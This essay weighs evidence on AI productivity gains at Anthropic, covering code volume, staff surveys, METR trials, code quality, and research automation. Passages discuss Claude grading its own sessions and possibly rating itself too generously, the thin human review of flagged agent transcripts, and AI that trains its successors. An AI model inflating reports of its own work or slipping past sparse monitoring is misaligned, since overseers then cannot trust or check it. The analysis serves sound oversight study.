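In October 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that engineers' productivity would even double if AI wrote 90% of their code. His main reason was that AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. He expected an especially small gain if staff were using AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most out of it, or to test their employer's product. That could well apply to Claude Tag, since Anthropic's own product engineers were its first users.

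A reader objected that developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of the code they submit. The reader argued that if AI wrote 90% of the committed code and productivity had not doubled, quality must have fallen far. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

The objection confuses quality with value. An engineer can have Claude build a flawless dashboard that hardly anyone needs. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses nearly the same example to explain why people can finish tasks much faster without their work becoming much more valuable.

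Some of the extra work is clearly valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gained less than four years' worth of engineering, though. It had left the errors alone when fixing them would have taken a person that long, so it presumably thought the fixes were worth less than that much of an engineer's time.

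### Eight times as many merged lines

Anthropic says in its report that its engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but the report uses two baselines. The introduction compares the average engineer's quarterly output with output from 2021 to 2025. A later passage compares the amount of code the typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the daily amount in 2024.

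The eightfold figure can't be exactly right for both baselines, because Anthropic also reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is probably correct, since it comes from the passage that describes the data. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, uses a third baseline, the first quarter of 2023, which should give about the same answer as 2024 because output hardly changed in between.

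Anthropic warns that the number of lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It adds that it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code. The total is still inflated because AI makes code easy to produce.

The less the extra code is worth, the more the eightfold figure overstates productivity. Suppose an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800. If each of the extra 700 lines is worth a tenth as much as one of the original 100, the engineer produces 1.7 times as much value as before. If each is worth a quarter as much, the engineer produces 2.75 times as much.

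The size of the increase is another reason to think that the extra code differs from the old code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled what the eightfold figure implies for the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A commenter on his post makes a simpler point. Suppose every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and meetings, and this work takes half of an engineer's time and can't go any faster. Then faster coding can at most double code output. An eightfold rise would be possible only if the other work had been at most an eighth of the job.

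That seems too low for a software engineer. Either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now do much less of it per line of code. Both are probably happening. Small bug fixes need little planning, and a commenter on Kwa's post said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

Given the eightfold figure, if Claude wrote exactly 80% of the merged lines in that quarter, the other 20%, including auto-generated files, would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's share therefore rose mainly because Claude added a lot of code, and much less because it took over lines that people would otherwise have written.

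### What employees estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams about their output with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the dashboards and deferred clean-up.

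Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the question's wording. The poll also covered researchers, so it doesn't measure the product team, and it took place three months before Anthropic published the 65% figure.

In an earlier survey, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), 132 engineers and researchers reported a much smaller average productivity gain of about 50%. They also said that around a quarter of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. A rise from 1.5-fold to fourfold in about seven months would be very fast, even with much better models. Part of the rise may not be real, because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions.

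Anthropic has also surveyed smaller groups for its system cards. According to a thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, power users in one of these surveys reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A mean that far above the median implies that a few people gave very high answers. The thread's author suspected the numbers were inflated.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the survey. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

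To test better questions, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. About half of them regularly used Claude Code. METR asked separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked, among other questions, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

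The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4-fold and twofold. METR had expected this gap, because people take on more of the tasks that AI makes easier, and many of those tasks matter less. It guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking about how long the work they did with AI would have taken by hand. They would never have done many of those tasks by hand. If the fourfold estimate from March overstates value as much as METR's speed answers did, the gain in value would be about 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold. This adjustment is rough because Anthropic's question was already narrower.

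Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in METR's experiments. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI were probably more likely to respond.

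### Controlled studies of developer speed

METR's first experiment was a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

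Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. We can't infer much about Claude Tag from the slowdown, because the models were much weaker and the developers knew their code unusually well. Their misjudgment is more relevant, because most of the evidence for large gains at Anthropic is self-assessment.

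METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It reported the results in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026):

| Experiment | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
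| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

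*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter. But the gains were small even on those tasks where developers expected the most help.

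Some participants also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was busy. This would be a bigger problem in a study of Claude Tag, which can fix a bug without anyone watching. Such a study would need to compare how much a whole team achieves with and without the tool, because timing one person on one task would miss most of the effect.

Records of real work avoid the problem of developers refusing to work without AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the study compared this with the time the staff spent. Claude Code appeared to make the tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person.

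The study's researcher regards these numbers as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain is substantially lower. The numbers cover only tasks done with Claude Code, some of which people may not have done otherwise. The overall gain also depends on how much of a person's work gets faster, as Amdahl's law describes. If tasks that used to take half of someone's time become five times faster, that person works only about 1.7 times faster overall.

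The latest experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

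Because both groups had AI, the result measures the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would be about 2.7 times as fast, but METR did not measure how much faster Opus 4.6 made people than no AI. The task also suits AI well, since the goal is fixed and a timer shows whether each change has helped. Even so, the pilot is good evidence that gains measured with 2025 models understate the gains at the end of 2026.

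METR has also studied Anthropic, but it measured how fast the company's models improve instead of how fast its developers work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

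This doesn't measure the product team's productivity, because product engineers don't train the models, and faster research doesn't necessarily speed up product development. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the assessment does show that two measures of the same company can differ widely. Lines of code per engineer had risen eightfold, while the pace of progress on the models had roughly doubled.

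No controlled study has measured the effect of Claude Tag itself. A 1.5-fold to threefold productivity gain for Anthropic's product engineers in mid-2026 would fit most of this evidence, but the true number could be outside that range, and the 65% share does little to narrow it down.

### Whether the code works

Anthropic's main evidence on quality is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic said this work would normally take two to three days.

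Claude judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. An AI model also sorted the tasks into four levels of difficulty, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Claude may rate its own work too highly, but the success rate also depends on users' corrections, which are visible in the transcript.

More seriously, the judge evaluates only the session, so a bug that appears two weeks after the merge doesn't lower the success rate. Users who check Claude's work less carefully also make fewer corrections, so the rate could rise without any improvement in the code. The 50-point increase is too large for this to be the whole explanation, especially since Anthropic's staff were switching to better models over the same months. The rate also covers Claude Code, so Claude Tag's could be higher or lower.

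Good code also has to be easy for other engineers to understand and build on. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though they did not all agree. It expected Claude's code to be better within a year. In a highlighted summary of the same passage, Anthropic states the parity as fact and omits the disagreement. It does not say how many employees held each view, and their judgements could be as unreliable as their estimates of their own speed.

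Even if the staff are right about equal quality per line, an engineer who merges eight times as many lines at the same bug rate also merges eight times as many bugs. To keep the total constant, the bug rate would have to fall by seven eighths, or reviews and tests would have to catch far more.

Independent evidence from other companies suggests that many have not managed this. Philipp Dubach cites research by DORA, a Google programme that studies how companies deliver software, which linked AI adoption to releasing more changes but also to having more trouble with them. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

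O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that the success rate of software builds has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A build is an automated attempt to assemble and test a program after a change. The lower rate shows that a lot of the new code doesn't work the first time, but it doesn't prove that released software has become worse, because a failed build stops a faulty change before it reaches users. O'Reilly also reports that less of the new code reaches production.

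O'Reilly also describes a Harvard Business School study in which 78 people used AI for tasks outside their own expertise. AI helped all of them equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, those whose skills were furthest from the subject did 13% worse than the experts. Claude Tag lets designers and product managers ask for code, and they may miss faults that an engineer would notice. At Anthropic an engineer often finishes the work, which should reduce this risk.

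In METR's second experiment, some developers reported that the quality of their code, the number of tests and the amount of documentation they wrote differed depending on whether they could use AI. Time savings alone can therefore understate or overstate AI's benefit. For example, if AI helps a developer write better tests in the same amount of time, measuring only time would miss the improvement.

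Critics of Anthropic's figures can also point to faults in its own products, such as a March 2026 bug that made Claude forgetful and got past both human and automated review. Claude may well have introduced the bug, since it was writing so much of the company's code by then. But human engineers release bugs too, and one case isn't enough to tell whether Claude releases more of them.

A much better test would be to compare Claude Tag's merged changes with other changes of similar size and difficulty, and count how many in each group later caused an incident or had to be reverted. The Claude Code team already tracks incidents and reverts, so Anthropic could probably make this comparison, but it didn't publish one with the 65% figure.

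## How much of Anthropic's other work Claude does

Anthropic's staff also use Claude outside product engineering, including for legal review and training the next models. The public evidence about office work is mostly individual stories, but Anthropic has published a measurement for research.

### Claude Tag outside engineering

Todorova describes how Steph Soderborg, who works on product strategy and operations, used Claude to prepare for a feature launch. Soderborg wanted to notify every sales rep who had requested the feature for a customer, but the requests were scattered across months of Slack messages. She told Claude where to search and what counted as a match, and pasted in an old list to show the format. Claude ran about 20 searches and, after about 26 minutes, posted a list of roughly 24 customer accounts with a link to each request.

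The links make it easy to check that each account belongs on the list, but not to check whether any are missing. Claude could not open the product feedback hub directly, so it found requests stored there only if someone had mentioned them in Slack. In a bigger job for Soderborg, Claude listed 37 product problems that large customers had reported in the previous week. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If all 52 were real, the first list missed nearly 30% of them.

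In the legal department, product counsel Molly Villagra set up a Slack channel where Claude reads marketing texts before the lawyers do. It looks for problems such as unsupported claims, checks facts, and explains to the marketer how to fix what it flags. If something needs legal approval, Claude tags a lawyer. Turnaround fell from a day or longer to 30 minutes per text.

Turnaround time includes waiting, so it can fall much more than the lawyers' workload. If a text used to wait a day for a 20-minute legal review, Claude could remove nearly all of the delay while saving the lawyer at most 20 minutes. The lawyers also concentrate on what Claude flags, so they may never see a problem it misses. Anthropic's legal team reviews every blog post before publication, so it presumably checked the 65% claim too, possibly with Claude's help.

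Todorova notes that these times are individual employees' experiences and that results vary. Anthropic also chose the examples for a post that promotes the product. The examples show that Claude Tag can do useful work outside engineering, but they don't measure its share of any department's work.

### How Anthropic measures research automation

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its first measurement of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measurement as a way for the public to follow how much AI is contributing to building its successors.

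The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, which appears to be the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

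Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude assigned the level of AI contribution.

Claude led about 26% of the work in August, and more than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly two thirds. None of the work was fully autonomous. IT之家 reports that Claude led under 1% in February, while KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives 1% for March.

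The increase is large, but a scale with fixed levels can make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in March, a modest improvement would have moved all of them up a level at about the same time.

Another weakness is that Claude is rating its own work. It might be too generous, and the records could also favour AI, because an agent logs nearly everything it does, whereas a researcher may work out the key idea on a walk and write one line about it in Slack. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures.

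Even if the ratings are right, they measure how much work Claude leads, which is very different from how much code it writes. A researcher who decides every step and has Claude write every line is still leading the task. So Claude can write most of the code while people direct almost all of the work. In January, Anthropic said Claude wrote 70 to 90% of the company's code, but by these ratings Claude led less than 1% of its research and development a month later.

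### The test of research judgment

*When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test of whether Claude could direct research. In each of 129 Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found a moment when one of its researchers, investigating an open-ended problem such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

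The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, chance could shift either result by about eight points up or down, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone astray, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better research judgment than they do. To check whether the judge simply favours AI, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. It reports in a footnote that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which shows that it does not.

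The two results can be combined. If researchers are going astray in a fraction *p* of moments, and all other moments resemble the strong ones, Claude's suggestion wins this share of the time:

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.1, Claude wins about 24% of the time. For Claude to win half the time, *p* would have to be about 0.68, with researchers going astray in more than two thirds of moments. This is only a rough guide, because real sessions also contain many moments between these extremes.

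Hindsight probably exaggerates the contrast. The judge knew whether the researcher's step had worked but had to guess whether Claude's untried suggestion would. That knowledge counts against the researcher in the first set and against Claude in the second. Also, a suggestion that only matched the researcher's strong move would not count as better. Anthropic has released newer models since the test, and they may well do better.

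### The employment study

On 16 October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published the fullest account so far of how AI has changed work across Anthropic. They used personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack threads, managers' scorecards from job interviews, and interviews with 17 employees, according to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*.

By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every human hour, which is the study's best-known figure. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research staff. Agents therefore worked 95% of the combined hours in research in August, while Claude led 26% of research and development that month by Anthropic's other measure. Employees can easily add agent hours by starting more agents, and the total includes time spent on failed approaches.

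Engineers also made 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025, according to the Korean summary. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Because it followed the same people over time, the difference can't be explained just by adopters having always been more productive. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, as the study notes, and some may have done so at the start of a big project that would have required a lot of code anyway.

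The study found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reverted agent-written and human-written code. This is better evidence of quality than staff opinions, though it covers agents in general, not Claude Tag, and the agents may have had easier tasks.

Outside engineering, sales reps closed more deals each and the company processed more contracts. The study's page lists these as key findings but gives no estimate of how much of the gain came from Claude Tag.

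Junior employees' share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* adds that the company had tripled in size over the past year and that the number of technical jobs was still growing, so the number of junior technical employees has probably risen. Even if technical staff had only doubled, a fall from 21% to 14% would mean a third more junior employees.

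AI is a plausible cause of the shift. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. A fast-growing company might also prefer experienced staff for other reasons.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic's commercial interest in the results is a good reason to want outside checks, especially on the claim that AI caused the changes, but hires are easy to count.

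### Human attention as the limit

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents at Anthropic spend 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for someone to respond. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents, or "meta-work" in the study's terms, rose from 10% to 22%.

Engineers and researchers could not read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates of how long an employee would need to read one week's output from their own agents:

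| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers and researchers have limited time, so they have to choose which parts of an agent's output to check. Nobody needs to read every word, just as a manager does not read every draft. But the choice is harder when agents communicate urgency badly. One engineer complained that they present trivial and serious problems with equal alarm.

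The same limit applies to safety monitoring. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of them reach a person.

Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent matters little if its next task was not worth doing. More agents would therefore add less than the six-to-one ratio might suggest, unless they also needed less supervision.

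### Is product code an early sign of automated research?

Anthropic's leaders see its use of AI for coding as part of a trend towards AI that builds itself. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company was seeing "early signs" of this. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

*When AI builds itself* argues that major new ideas in AI are rare and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This work needs many of the same skills as product engineering. Even if Claude never became good at choosing problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

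Claude is very good at speeding up AI training code when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Claude has also run a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far each team closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed all their experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

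METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before also suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's benchmark analysis put the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

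Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version of its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

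Faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also need computing power and time to run. In spring 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later estimate of a doubling fits Redwood's guess better, since the productivity gain is unlikely to have grown tenfold within months. But METR measured progress only on well-defined tasks.

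On a sceptical reading, writing product code is weak evidence of an ability to choose research problems. A bug report describes what Claude Tag has to fix, and tests can show whether the fix works. Someone who chooses a research direction may not learn for months whether it was a good choice. Anthropic wrote in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. The 20% result on strong human moves supports this, and those moves were only single steps within a problem that a person had already chosen.

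Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Because the tasks came from Epoch AI, the results do not show how well Claude does research with Anthropic's tools and data.

The order of events somewhat supports the "early sign" reading. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the start of 2026, and the share of research it led rose from about 1% to 26% over the following months. But this is one case at one company, and better models could have caused both changes. The 65% figure adds little to this evidence because it does not cover research or show change over time.

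*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks of AI ability may not reflect how much research companies have automated. It proposes more direct measures, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. If Claude were replacing researchers, and not just helping them, Anthropic would probably spend a growing share of its research budget on computing power rather than salaries.
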